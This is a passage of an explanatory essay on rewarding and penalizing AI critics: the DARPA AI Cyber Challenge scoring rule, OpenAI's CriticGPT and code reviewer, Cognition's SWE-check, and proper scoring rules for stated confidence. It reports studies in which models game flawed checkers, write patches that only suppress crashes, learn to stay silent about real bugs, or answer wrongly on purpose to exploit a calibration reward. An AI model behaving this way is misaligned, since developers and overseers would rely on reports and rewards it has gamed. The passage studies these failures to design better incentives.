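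Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to system crashes rather than accuracy. Theori and Trail of Bits both did well early on and then almost stopped scoring, probably because one program, Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space. If either system had kept running, the multiplier might not have decided second place. A bug in 42-b3yond-6ug's submission software cost it most of its patch points. All the teams competed under the same rule, so we know how much the multiplier lowered scores but not how many more wrong claims the systems would have made without it.

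Team Atlanta credits its win to a conservative strategy. The multiplier can't have made much difference. If the team had lost 7.2% of its points, as Theori did, it would have scored about 28 fewer points and still won by about 145. Its 136 points from bundles mattered far more. The team earned those points directly by carefully matching proofs and patches, and 35 of its 36 bundles were correct.

### Using proofs against rivals

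A patch had to stop every crash that any team, or the organizers, had produced for the same flaw. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) notes that a team could therefore use its proofs of a flaw to defeat rivals' patches and lower their accuracy. A team could do this purely to hurt a competitor, but it would work only if the patch had left part of the flaw open. Each extra proof also slightly reduced the points the team got for that flaw, though it did not hurt the team's accuracy. The competition could tolerate hostile motives here because judging the evidence did not require trusting the accuser.

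But patches are harder to judge than crashes. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write patches for the planted flaws. Human reviewers found that 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Some suppressed the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. A developer who trained an AI system on the automatic checks alone would have rewarded all 53. Crashes found by competing teams can expose some of these bad patches, but not those that stop the crash by breaking something else.

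### Accuracy or silence

Every team removed duplicate proofs before submitting, and four also looked for the smallest set of patches that would cover all the crashes they knew of. Removing duplicates saves the recipient work and loses nothing if the system identifies them correctly. But five of the planted flaws were in one function of shadowsocks-libev, a networking program, and differed only in their line numbers, so coarse filters treated them as one flaw. A flaw in another program, systemd, caused a crash only on the second run. The organizers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems tried it once and threw away a valid proof. These systems withheld true claims because their own checks were stricter than the adjudicator's. They gained little by doing so, since a duplicate sent soon after the first proof reduced that proof's value only slightly, and a few failed proofs barely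 lowered the score.

Patches without proof of the flaw called for more caution. In the semifinal, a system could get credit for a patch only if it had also proved the flaw. The final dropped this requirement because it disadvantaged systems that were good at patching but poor at finding crashes. Three systems submitted unproven patches, all after waiting. Theori's waited at least 45 minutes and also considered how well its earlier patches had done. Fuzzing Brain's waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse's until 30 minutes before the deadline. During the wait, a system might find a crash and test the patch against it.

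Waiting until halfway reduced a patch's value from 6 points to 4.5. In the example above, that delay loses 1.5 points if the patch is right and saves at most about 0.55 if waiting shows it to be wrong. Waiting raises the expected score only for patches with less than about a 27% chance of being right, and only if it exposes nearly all the bad ones. Fuzzing Brain's patches, proven and unproven together, were right 23% of the time, so its delay may have saved about as many points as it lost. Outside a contest, a maintainer would usually prefer a tested patch to an untested one that arrived six hours earlier. So this kind of delay mostly improves accuracy, unless the system never submits the patch.

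Team Atlanta's system could also write patches without proofs, but the team chose not to submit any after testing the idea on its own benchmark. By its count, Theori got three correct patches this way. They would have been worth between 9 and 18 points before the multiplier, about as many as Theori lost to inaccuracy overall. Unproven patches are most useful for flaws that are easy to see in the code but hard to trigger, and a system that never submits them leaves those flaws unreported.

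The assessments are the clearest example of systems giving no verdict. During the final, the organizers sent out 13 reports in the style of automatic code scanners, eight describing real flaws and five describing nonexistent ones. The systems built by Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain endorsed a report if it matched a crash they had found. Otherwise they generally gave no verdict, although Fuzzing Brain's system could also endorse a report based on a language model's judgment. None of the three called a report wrong, since failing to find a crash doesn't prove that there isn't one.

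Trail of Bits' system assessed one of the 13 reports and got it right, which gave it perfect accuracy but only 1 point. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug, which relied mainly on a language model's assessment, judged all 13, got ten right and earned 9.7 points. Calling every report valid would have produced eight correct answers. Requiring a crash did not guarantee accuracy, because Team Atlanta's system matched crashes to two of the false reports.

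The multiplier gave Trail of Bits little reason for such caution. On a challenge where a system already had a proof, a patch and a bundle worth 12 points, a wrong assessment would have lowered the score by about 0.05 points, while a right one would have added up to 1, so even an assessment with a 50% chance of being right was worth submitting. The team may have valued accuracy for its own sake. Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* lists accuracy first among the system's "keys to success".

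Because r counts only what a system submits, a system that is usually right can get the same multiplier as one that submits only when it is certain. A system that holds back loses only the points it could have earned for new findings. The organizers had planted the flaws themselves, so they could measure how many the systems missed, but nobody has a list of all the flaws in ordinary software.

Whether a system should withhold uncertain claims depends on who checks them. Shellphish's system held patches for at least an hour and ran test inputs against each patched program for five minutes. All 11 of its patches were accurate. Theori's system submitted 52 more patches and fixed nine more flaws, though Shellphish also had technical failures, so its caution doesn't explain the whole difference. Software can check 52 patches with little effort. Having an engineer check them, at the $150 per report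 assumed earlier for curl, would cost $7,800, or about $870 for each additional fix. Whether that is worth paying depends on how serious the flaws are.

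## OpenAI's code reviewer: training a critic to raise fewer false alarms

The AI Cyber Challenge deducted points from finished systems. A developer can also apply the penalty during training to change the critic itself. OpenAI has trained two critics that look for bugs in code. How well such a critic works depends on its precision, the share of its accusations that are right, and its recall, the share of real faults it reports. Training that raises one often lowers the other.

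### CriticGPT and its planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. It read a question and ChatGPT's answer, quoted passages of the code and commented on what was wrong with them. The contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers for training overlook many bugs, and OpenAI wanted CriticGPT to help them.

Contractors rating a critic may not be able to tell whether it missed a bug if they can't find the bug themselves. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors were supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, noting whether each one found the planted bug and whether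 it contained a nitpick or an invented problem. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and its scores served as CriticGPT's training reward. The researchers set no fixed penalty for false alarms, so the penalty depended on how far an invented bug lowered a critique in the contractors' rankings.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, although the human reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. The critic also reviewed training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When it raised a problem, a contractor who read the critique substantially lowered the answer's rating 24% of the time. A second contractor working without critiques did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic clearly found problems people had missed, but about three in four of its complaints here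 were wrong or too minor to matter.

CriticGPT invented bugs less often than ChatGPT did, but much more often than people working alone. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft and deleted the claims they didn't believe reported invented bugs less often than CriticGPT, but more often than people working alone. They caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did by itself.

McAleese and colleagues also found that models which invented more bugs caught more real ones. They used a search procedure to choose a point on this trade-off. For each answer, the critic wrote four possible comments, kept the two continuations that the reward model scored highest, and extended those, over four rounds. This produced 28 candidate critiques, from which the procedure chose the one with the highest value of

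reward-model score + m × number of comments.

Here m is a bonus for each accusation. An extra comment is included if it lowers the reward-model score by less than m. Raising m increased the average critique from two comments to five, which covered more of the serious problems but also included more spurious ones. An operator could therefore adjust the tradeoff between missed problems and false alarms without retraining anything. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required a separate set of ratings for each.

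### What a comment has to be worth

The reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025 is for developers instead of contractors. It reads proposed changes to a program and can search all the surrounding code and run it. The team wants its findings to maximize pB − (1 − p)H − V, the sum introduced earlier, where B is the cost saved, H is the cost of a false alarm, and V is the cost of human checking.

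Suppose that the reviewer suspects two parts of a program of writing to the same file at once, and that it has a 60% chance of being right. Catching the bug now would save $300 in later repairs. The developer needs 15 minutes, or $25, to check the comment, and a false alarm costs another $40 in needless edits and lost trust. The comment is then worth

0.6 × 300 − 25 − 0.4 × 40 = $139,

and a comment of this kind breaks even at a 19% chance of being right.

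It is easy to underestimate how long checking a comment takes. In a talk about the system, Trębacz recalled dismissing a comment on some old code, then needing an hour to discover that it was right. If an hour costs $100, the value of the example falls to $64 and the break-even probability rises to 41%.

Trębacz and colleagues publish no values for the terms and call their balance "an opinionated guess". Developers can adjust that balance for their own projects with written instructions, which can range from reporting only critical bugs to reporting everything.

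By default the reviewer gives up some recall for precision, because developers will bypass a noisy tool. Suppose a series of changes contains 100 bugs. A thorough reviewer makes 320 comments and finds 80 of them, while a restrained one makes 70 comments and finds 50. Only 12% of the thorough reviewer's 250 extra comments are right, which is below the 19% threshold, so they are not worth having even if developers read every one. If developers skip more than about 37% of the thorough reviewer's comments and none of the restrained one's, the thorough reviewer also prevents fewer bugs.

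GPT-5 found more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it was given better evidence, through access to the whole codebase and the ability to run it. Dedicated training improved the results further.

### What the deployment figures measure

Inside OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% lead to an edit, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. In October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.

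Programmers may edit their code even when a comment is wrong, because complying can be quicker than checking, especially when Codex writes the edit. If only half of the edits fixed a real problem, precision would be about 26%, which is high enough if checking takes 15 minutes but too low if it takes an hour.

A comment that leads to no edit isn't necessarily a false alarm, either. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, written for OpenAI's competitor Cursor, Zhao compares AI reviewers on public projects. Zhao reports that developers had addressed 45% of Codex's comments and 78% of those from Cursor's own Bugbot by the time they merged the change. Zhao treats unresolved comments as false positives, but the developer may have put off the fix or never read the comment. According to *CodeReviewBench* (2026), over half of the changes that bots review get no human activity afterwards.

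The lower rate for Codex's own changes is hard to interpret for the same reasons. The rate matters because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and it might come to write code with problems that its own reviews don't catch. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing the two rates, which they consider similar so far.

None of these figures measures recall. A reviewer that commented rarely, and only on obvious problems, could score close to 100% on edits and reactions. Trębacz and colleagues also report fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, which is better evidence, but they give no number, and the code generators were improving too. They warn that teams may take a clean review as a guarantee of safety. If they do, people stop looking for bugs themselves, and a missed bug does more harm than it would with no reviewer.

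To measure recall, testers need a list of the actual bugs. OpenAI's list contains only issues that people had already confirmed, so testers can't use it to tell whether a new finding is right. *CodeReviewBench* describes the same problem. Reviewers went through 50 code changes several times, and each pass found real issues that the previous one had missed. Published precision figures may therefore be too low. *OpenCodeReview* (2026), which presents a competing reviewer, measured Anthropic's Claude Code at 7–8% precision and 23–29% recall with two models, and at 16% precision and 13% recall with a third. Some of the comments counted as false may describe real bugs that nobody had listed.

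### Why one price doesn't fit both jobs

When OpenAI trains a model to write code, it also uses automatic critics to score the attempts. Trębacz and colleagues want these critics to catch as many mistakes as possible and accept that they will be over-sensitive. No developer reads the accusations, so checking them costs almost nothing and nobody loses patience. If a false alarm in training wastes $5 and a correct accusation is still worth $300, the break-even probability is under 2%, compared with 19% for the developer above. The right stake for a critic that earns 100 points per upheld accusation would then be about 24 points in the developer's case and under 2 in training.

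The two errors also affect the code generator differently. A false alarm withholds a reward the generator earned, while a missed fault rewards it for bad work, which it then learns to repeat. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on arithmetic with deliberately flawed checkers. One checker rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark and eventually scored about as well as they did with a perfect checker, but took longer to get there. Another checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and the models' scores leveled off early. When the accepted word was "python", the models began writing imitation program output instead of doing the arithmetic, and their scores fell to nearly zero.

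But an over-sensitive critic can do harm in training. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) found that tests which wrongly failed correct code made a code generator train worse, perhaps because the model abandoned sound algorithms. *RLVP* (2026) tested a critic that caught every violation but raised false alarms about 6% of the time. When every attempt failed the task, this critic was useless as a training reward, while a fixed rule with the same reward values worked. If a model fails every time, only the critic's verdicts distinguish its attempts, so a few errors may be enough to hide the real differences between them.

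Trębacz and colleagues add that a generator trained to please one critic may learn overcautious or stylized code, which would annoy developers. OpenAI therefore trains the reviewer as a separate task. A critic trained to state its confidence could in principle both review code and train the generator, with a different confidence cutoff for each.

### When the penalty produces silence

Some penalty seems necessary, since language models tend to accuse too readily. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that they often reject correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. The software company Cognition met the problem while training SWE-check, a bug detector for its code editor. Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE-Check*, report that early versions flagged many harmless changes. These versions aimed to maximize a standard score that combines precision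 P and recall R,

(1 + β²)PR/(β²P + R),

with β = 1, which treats the two alike. The team switched to β = 0.5, which favors precision.

The reward for a single report then became ½P + R. The larger weight on recall doesn't by itself show a preference for recall, because the weights also depend on the model's initial precision and recall. Differentiating the score gives precision a weight of R²/(β²P²) relative to recall. A weight of one half at β = 0.5 means that recall was initially about 35% of precision. With β = 1, precision would have had a weight of one eighth, so switching to β = 0.5 quadrupled the relative penalty for a false alarm.

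Under this reward, an empty report earns the maximum on a clean change and nothing on a buggy one. A critic with one suspicion about an otherwise clean change therefore gains by reporting it only if it is more than 50% sure. If it has already reported one certain bug, it needs to be only 33% sure of a second. The first comment on a change therefore requires the most confidence. If 80% of the training changes were clean, a critic that never reported anything would earn 80% of the maximum reward.

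SWE-check kept reporting bugs despite the higher penalty for false alarms. On held-out tasks like those in training, its combined score at β = 1 matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model. On bugs from Cognition's own code, it still trailed by 0.29, down from 0.49. Feng and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately, so we can't tell how many correct reports the higher penalty suppressed.

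Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small coding models to judge short Python functions, half of which had a planted one-line bug. Answering "correct" always earned a reward of 0.3, even on a buggy function, to imitate a bug that the available tests miss. Answering "buggy" required a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. A working counterexample earned a larger reward, which varied between training runs, and a failed one earned nothing, so every accusation put 0.3 at stake. Before this training, one model's counterexamples for buggy functions worked 73.5% of the time. The table shows the same model after 100 training steps at each reward level. The break-even probabilities and precision figures are calculated from the published numbers.

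| Payment for a working counterexample | Break-even probability | Recall | Sound functions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 66% | 20% | 77% |
| 0.388 | 77% | 0% | 0% | none flagged |
| 0.51 | 59% | 39% | 3% | 93% |
| 0.817 | 37% | 74% | 21% | 78% |
| 1.225 | 24% | 93% | 55% | 63% |

In the row with zero recall, the average reward for accusing a buggy function was 0.285, only 5% less than for staying silent. The break-even formula suggests that such a critic should drop its weaker accusations and keep the ones it can prove. Instead it dropped all of them within 20 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov explain this partly by spillover, meaning that training on the sound functions makes "correct" more likely on the buggy ones too, especially early on. At a reward of 0.51, accusing was better than staying silent, yet recall still fell to zero before it began to recover,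 so a developer who stopped that run after 30 steps would have had a critic that made no accusations.

Silence can also become permanent, because a critic that makes no accusations never earns the reward for a good one and so gets no practice. Starting with a larger reward helps. In a second task, models had to prove that a conclusion did not follow from a set of rules. Three runs that began with a larger reward kept reporting at least 67% of such cases after the reward was cut. Three that started with the lower reward fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to at most 47%. On an easier version of the task, Bottman and Oblomkov also examined the internal activations of models that had stopped reporting. A simple classifier could still use these to distinguish cases where the conclusion followed from cases where it did not, so the models had kept the relevant information but stopped acting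 on it.

A critic can learn to stay silent even if its developer sets no penalty for false alarms. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *VULPO*, rewarded a vulnerability detector for naming the right category of flaw, or for correctly saying that the code had none. Calling code safe was much easier than naming a flaw, so the model learned to call all code safe, although half of the samples were vulnerable. In response, Li and colleagues raised both the rewards and the penalties on vulnerable samples and gave credit for locating and explaining the flaw.

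The opposite can happen when most of the training code is faulty. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to judge competitive-programming solutions, 85% of which were wrong. When they rewarded only the verdict, the critic mostly stopped running tests, and its accuracy on new programs stayed below 58%. They then rewarded a correct accusation with 0.05 and an input that broke the program with 0.75.

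Deng and colleagues also tried a penalty of 0.5 for passing faulty code, the reverse of a penalty for false alarms. Judging from their percentages, missed faults on 630 hard test programs fell from 46 to 31, while false alarms rose from 49 to 78. The critic's precision in flagging faulty code fell from 88% to 83%, and its recall rose from 89% to 93%. They left the penalty out of the final version because a false alarm can also cause a good program to be discarded.

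### Finding a silent critic with planted faults

In use, a silent critic looks just like a critic reading sound code. Planted faults, like those in DARPA's contest, can distinguish the two. If a critic misses all of 50 planted faults, we can be 95% confident that its recall on faults of that kind is below 6%. (Blockchain designers have also used planted faults to make checking pay.)

The test must also include sound code. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained their model only on buggy functions, it reported 100% of the bugs by step 20. By step 30 it was also calling every sound function buggy, but a test with only planted bugs would still have given it a perfect score.

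A critic can also do well on planted bugs but fail to report others. The version of CriticGPT that OpenAI trained without the search procedure learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The planted bugs were more severe and harder to spot than the ones people had noticed in ChatGPT's ordinary output. McAleese and colleagues kept them in the training data because critics trained only on unaltered code performed much worse, and they tested CriticGPT on both planted and naturally occurring bugs.

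A project's own history is another source of known faults. SWE-check builds its training data by tracing bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs. These bugs occurred naturally and their locations are known, but the data includes only bugs that somebody eventually found.

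## Language models that bet on other models' answers

A critic that can only accuse or stay silent makes the same accusation whether it is 55% or 95% sure. If it also chooses how much to stake, the amount may show how sure it is. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, tested this idea in a small pilot with hypotheses registered in advance.

Six language models answered 100 arithmetic and logic questions, such as whether 9,835,109 is a prime number. Three other models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) then predicted whether each answer was right. The predictors saw the question and a short description of the answering model, but not its name or its answer. When they predicted that an answer was wrong, they based this accusation on the model's general ability and the question's difficulty.

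The predictors went through the questions in four rounds of 25 and learned after each round which answers had been right. In half of the runs they only made predictions. In the other half they started with 1,000,000 fictional coins, were told to end with as many as possible, and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction. A correct prediction won the amount staked, and a wrong one lost it. A predictor could not stake more in a round than it owned. Each predictor completed three runs of each kind, giving 5,400 predictions with bets and 5,400 without.

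Accuracy was 81.5% with bets and 79.1% without. If betting had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 9% of the time (p = 0.089), so the pilot doesn't establish that betting makes predictions more accurate. Besides the bets, the instructions also differed in how they addressed the model, as "a careful forecaster" in one kind of run and "an expert gambler and forecaster" in the other.

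Prediction accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points from the first round to the last in the betting runs, compared with 2.9 points in the other runs (p = 0.011), partly because the betting runs started 4.1 points lower. Four of the answering models were right 90% to 97% of the time, and the other two 22% and 38%. Predicting that the four would always be right and the two always wrong would have scored 86.2%, close to the 87.2% that the betting runs reached in the last round, so much of the improvement probably came from working out which models were weak.

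### What the size of a bet revealed

| Coins staked | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–39,999 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Larger bets were right more often, and only two of the 170 largest were wrong. But bets could also grow because predictors had more coins, not only because they were more confident. By the start of the last round, the average predictor had 4.3 million coins, enough to bet about 29,000 on each of the round's 150 predictions, compared with 6,667 in the first round. Predictors were also becoming more accurate as their coins grew. The 89.1% in the third row is close to the average for all bets in the last round, so it may largely reflect when those bets were made.

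The choice of bets might explain the 98.8%, though timing can't. According to Todasco, Qwen concentrated its large bets on easy questions and strong models. A bet that a strong model answered an easy question correctly is not an accusation, and Todasco gives no separate accuracy figures for bets that an answer was wrong. We therefore don't know whether the accusations with the largest stakes would be the most accurate. The 170 bets also weren't independent, since all nine betting runs covered the same 600 combinations of question and model.

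Stakes may also depend on recent wins and losses. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), six models played slot machines. Five of them used more language about chasing losses when they could vary their bets, and some took more risks with winnings than with their starting money. None of Todasco's predictors lost money in any round, so we can't tell from the pilot how they would bet after a loss. One of them, Qwen, also bet far too cautiously for its instructions. It staked a single coin on each of its 150 predictions in the first round of one run, although 70% were right. That round accounts for about a sixth of all the bets in the table's first row.

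Todasco describes the results as estimates from a small pilot. Todasco did only nine runs of each kind, by hand, on the models' websites. The questions were mostly simple arithmetic with answers a program could check, and the coins had no value outside the prompt.

### Why even-odds bets hide confidence

Let p be the chance that a prediction is right. At even odds, a stake of s coins has an expected gain of

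ps − (1 − p)s = (2p − 1)s.

If p is above one half, every extra coin staked raises the expected gain, so a gambler who wants the most coins on average bets the maximum whether it is 51% or 99% sure. With a maximum of 100,000 coins, the expected gain is 2,000 coins at 51% and 98,000 at 99%, but the bet is the same size.

In the pilot, the limit on total stakes partly hid this problem. With 1,000,000 coins, a predictor can place about ten bets at the maximum of 100,000. To maximize its expected coins, it should place those on its ten surest predictions and stake the minimum on the rest. An observer would learn which ten it was surest of, but not how sure it was. With 15 million coins, it could stake the maximum on all 150 predictions.

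A gambler who dislikes risk bets less when less sure. The best-known rule for doing this comes from the mathematician John Kelly, who showed in 1956, as *KellyBench* (2026) recounts, that a repeat gambler's money grows fastest in the long run if each bet maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. For an even-odds bet of a fraction f of the gambler's wealth, the quantity to maximize is

p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

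Setting its derivative to zero gives p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), and solving for f gives

f = 2p − 1.

The gambler stakes 2% of its wealth when it is 51% sure, 50% when it is 75% sure and 98% when it is 99% sure. If p is below one half, it doesn't bet on this outcome. An observer who knows the gambler's wealth and that it follows Kelly's rule can work out p from the stake.

Neither condition is safe to assume for a language model. A bet of 40,000 from a bankroll of 1,000,000 is a 4% stake, which Kelly's rule would prescribe for a single bet at 52% confidence, but the pilot's bets of that size were right 99% of the time. The predictors had to divide their coins among 150 bets at once, so each stake depended on the other bets in the round and did not correspond to any fixed probability. Gamblers often stake only part of what Kelly's rule prescribes, in case their estimates are off. A 20% stake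 could mean 60% confidence if the gambler follows the full rule, or 70% if they stake half of what it prescribes.

That caution is sensible, because overconfidence leads to heavy losses under Kelly's rule. Suppose an accuser is right 60% of the time but believes it is right 90% of the time. It then stakes 80% of its wealth on each accusation. It gains 16% per bet on average, but only because of a few very lucky runs. In a typical long run, it loses about 25% of its wealth per bet. With three or more outcomes, even the average can be negative. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a forecaster who is more accurate than the market but loses money on average by following Kelly's rule.

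### A stake that rewards the true probability

A designer can avoid these problems with a proper scoring rule, which makes honesty pay best on average. Let the accuser pick a number s between 0 and 1. It pays a fee of s² in any case and receives 2s if the adjudicator upholds the charge. It therefore gains 2s − s² if it is right and loses s² if it is wrong. Its expected gain is

p(2s − s²) − (1 − p)s² = 2ps − s² = p² − (s − p)².

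The last term is zero when s equals p and lowers the gain otherwise, so the accuser does best by stating its true probability. A small error lowers the gain only slightly, by 0.01 if the stated probability is off by 0.1, compared with 0.25 if it is off by 0.5.

On a 100-point scale, an accuser that is 25% sure and says so gains 43.75 points if right and loses 6.25 if wrong, an average gain of 6.25. If it claimed to be 90% sure instead, it would gain 99 or lose 81, an average loss of 36. This scoring rule is a version of the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 to evaluate weather forecasts.

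The logarithmic rule also makes honesty the best policy. It pays ln s if the charge succeeds and ln(1 − s) if it fails.

| Stated probability | Quadratic rule, right | Quadratic rule, wrong | Logarithmic rule, right | Logarithmic rule, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.19 | −0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| 50% | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 90% | +0.99 | −0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | +1.00 | −0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
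| 99.9% | +1.00 | −1.00 | −0.00 | −6.91 |

Under the logarithmic rule, the loss from a failed charge has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the accuser claimed certainty. The rule therefore distinguishes sharply between 99% and 99.9% confidence, while the quadratic rule barely does. This could be useful where a confident false charge would be disastrous, but no bond can cover an unlimited loss, and one mistaken ruling could wipe out all of an honest accuser's earnings. The logarithmic rule also never pays more than zero, so an accuser has no reason to take part voluntarily. A fixed payment for taking part would solve this, but it would also go to anyone who filed a worthless charge and gave it a probability of zero.

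Both rules assume that the accuser cares only about its average payment, which is reasonable for a model in training. But a person or firm with little money may understate its confidence, since a lower s brings the two possible payments closer together. Under the quadratic rule, an accuser that weighs risk as Kelly's gambler does and has just enough money to cover the largest possible loss would report about 36% when it is 50% sure.

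### Many small bets in one

The simplest scoring rule of all is a fixed reward and stake. It reveals only whether the accuser's probability is above the break-even point.

The quadratic rule combines many such bets. Suppose the designer offers a tiny bet at every threshold t between 0 and 1, which pays 2(1 − t) if the charge succeeds and loses 2t if it fails, each multiplied by a tiny width dt. The break-even probability of each bet is 2t/2, or t. An accuser with probability p should accept every bet with a threshold below p and refuse the others. Stating a probability s amounts to accepting all the bets from 0 to s. The gains add up to

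∫₀ˢ 2(1 − t) dt = 2s − s²,

and the losses add up to

∫₀ˢ 2t dt = s².

These are the payments of the quadratic rule. The statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a combination of threshold bets. The rules differ in how much weight they give each threshold (*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, 2023). The quadratic rule weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic rule gives threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), so it weights the bet at 99% about 25 times as heavily as the one at 50% (*Every pooling rule has its world*, 2026).

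Leonard Savage had described the same family of rules in 1971 using a curve, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains them the same way. The curve shows the average payment to an honest accuser for each probability p. Under the quadratic rule, it is p². The tangent to the curve at the stated probability s gives the payments for that statement. Its height at p = 1 is the payment for being right, and its height at p = 0 is the payment for being wrong. An accuser that states s when its true probability is p receives, on average, the height of that tangent at p. Since the curve bends upward, it never falls below any of its tangents, so misstating the probability never earns more on average than stating it truthfully. With a fixed reward and stake, the curve is flat at zero up to the break-even point and then rises in a straight line. Because it bends only at that point, the accuser's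 choice reveals only whether its probability is above or below it.

Splitting a rule into bets also helps solve a practical problem, which is that the quadratic rule rewards even the weakest suspicion. An honest accuser earns p² on average. At 100 points per unit, a program that files 100,000 charges, each with a 1% chance of being right, earns about 1,000 points. If checking a charge costs 40 points, checking them all costs the recipient 4 million. The recipient could refuse to check or score any charge below 20%, but an accuser that is 15% sure would then gain 2 points on average by claiming 20%.

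The solution is to remove the bets below 0.20. If the accuser states a probability s, it then gains 2s − s² − 0.36 if it is right and loses s² − 0.04 if it is wrong. A claim of 50%, for example, gains 0.39 or loses 0.21. An accuser that is less than 20% sure loses on average by claiming any probability above 20%, so it stays silent. An accuser that is more than 20% sure does best by stating its true probability. The recipient gets the same filter as with a fixed stake, plus a probability that helps it decide which accusations to check first.

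If the recipient then doesn't check some low-confidence accusations and pays nothing for them, accusers again have a reason to exaggerate their confidence. Dividing each payment by the probability that the accusation is checked would remove that reason.

### Training models with a scoring rule

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a language model to answer questions and state its confidence. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that 1 or 0 and the stated confidence, s. A right answer therefore earned 2s − s² and a wrong one −s², as in the quadratic rule above. The questions required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed.

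A model trained only to give right answers had a calibration error of 0.37, meaning its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. A model trained with the scoring rule had an error of 0.03 and almost the same accuracy, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%.

But a model that is right 62.1% of the time could have a calibration error of zero by always stating 62.1%. Its average squared error would be about 0.24, only slightly worse than the trained model's 0.21. Given one right and one wrong answer, the trained model assigned higher confidence to the right one 69% of the time. An accuser with the same abilities could accurately estimate how often its accusations succeed, but would be much less able to predict which ones will succeed.

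The model must also be rewarded for being right, because otherwise it can earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small model with only the Brier score or only the logarithmic score. Its accuracy fell to almost zero, even on easy math problems that the same model got right 95% of the time when trained for correctness.

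A milder version of this occurs if the developer keeps the reward of 1 but doubles the squared penalty. An honest answer then earns, on average,

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1),

which is negative when p is below one half. A model less than 50% sure does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the hardest reading questions fell from 21% to 10%, and on the easiest from 63% to 53%. With the ordinary penalty, an honest answer earns p², and accuracy hardly changed. For a critic, making a charge with zero confidence is much like staying silent. A developer who puts too much weight on calibration could therefore get a critic that gives up on the hardest faults, much as some of the code critics described earlier stopped reporting bugs.

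### Stating the penalty in the question

A model can also adjust to a penalty that it reads in its instructions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that tests tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the fixed-stake rule with a reward of 1 and a break-even probability of t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

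Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found the same in four tests a year later. A stated penalty for unfounded accusations would let one critic both review code for developers and score training attempts.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the proposal that gives credit for "I don't know" instead of deducting points for mistakes. If a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0.75, a model trying to maximize its score should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, the same threshold as with a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. The two versions create the same incentives on a test with a fixed number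 of questions, but not in a scheme where accusers decide how many reports to file, because the credit version would let anyone collect 0.75 points for each empty report.

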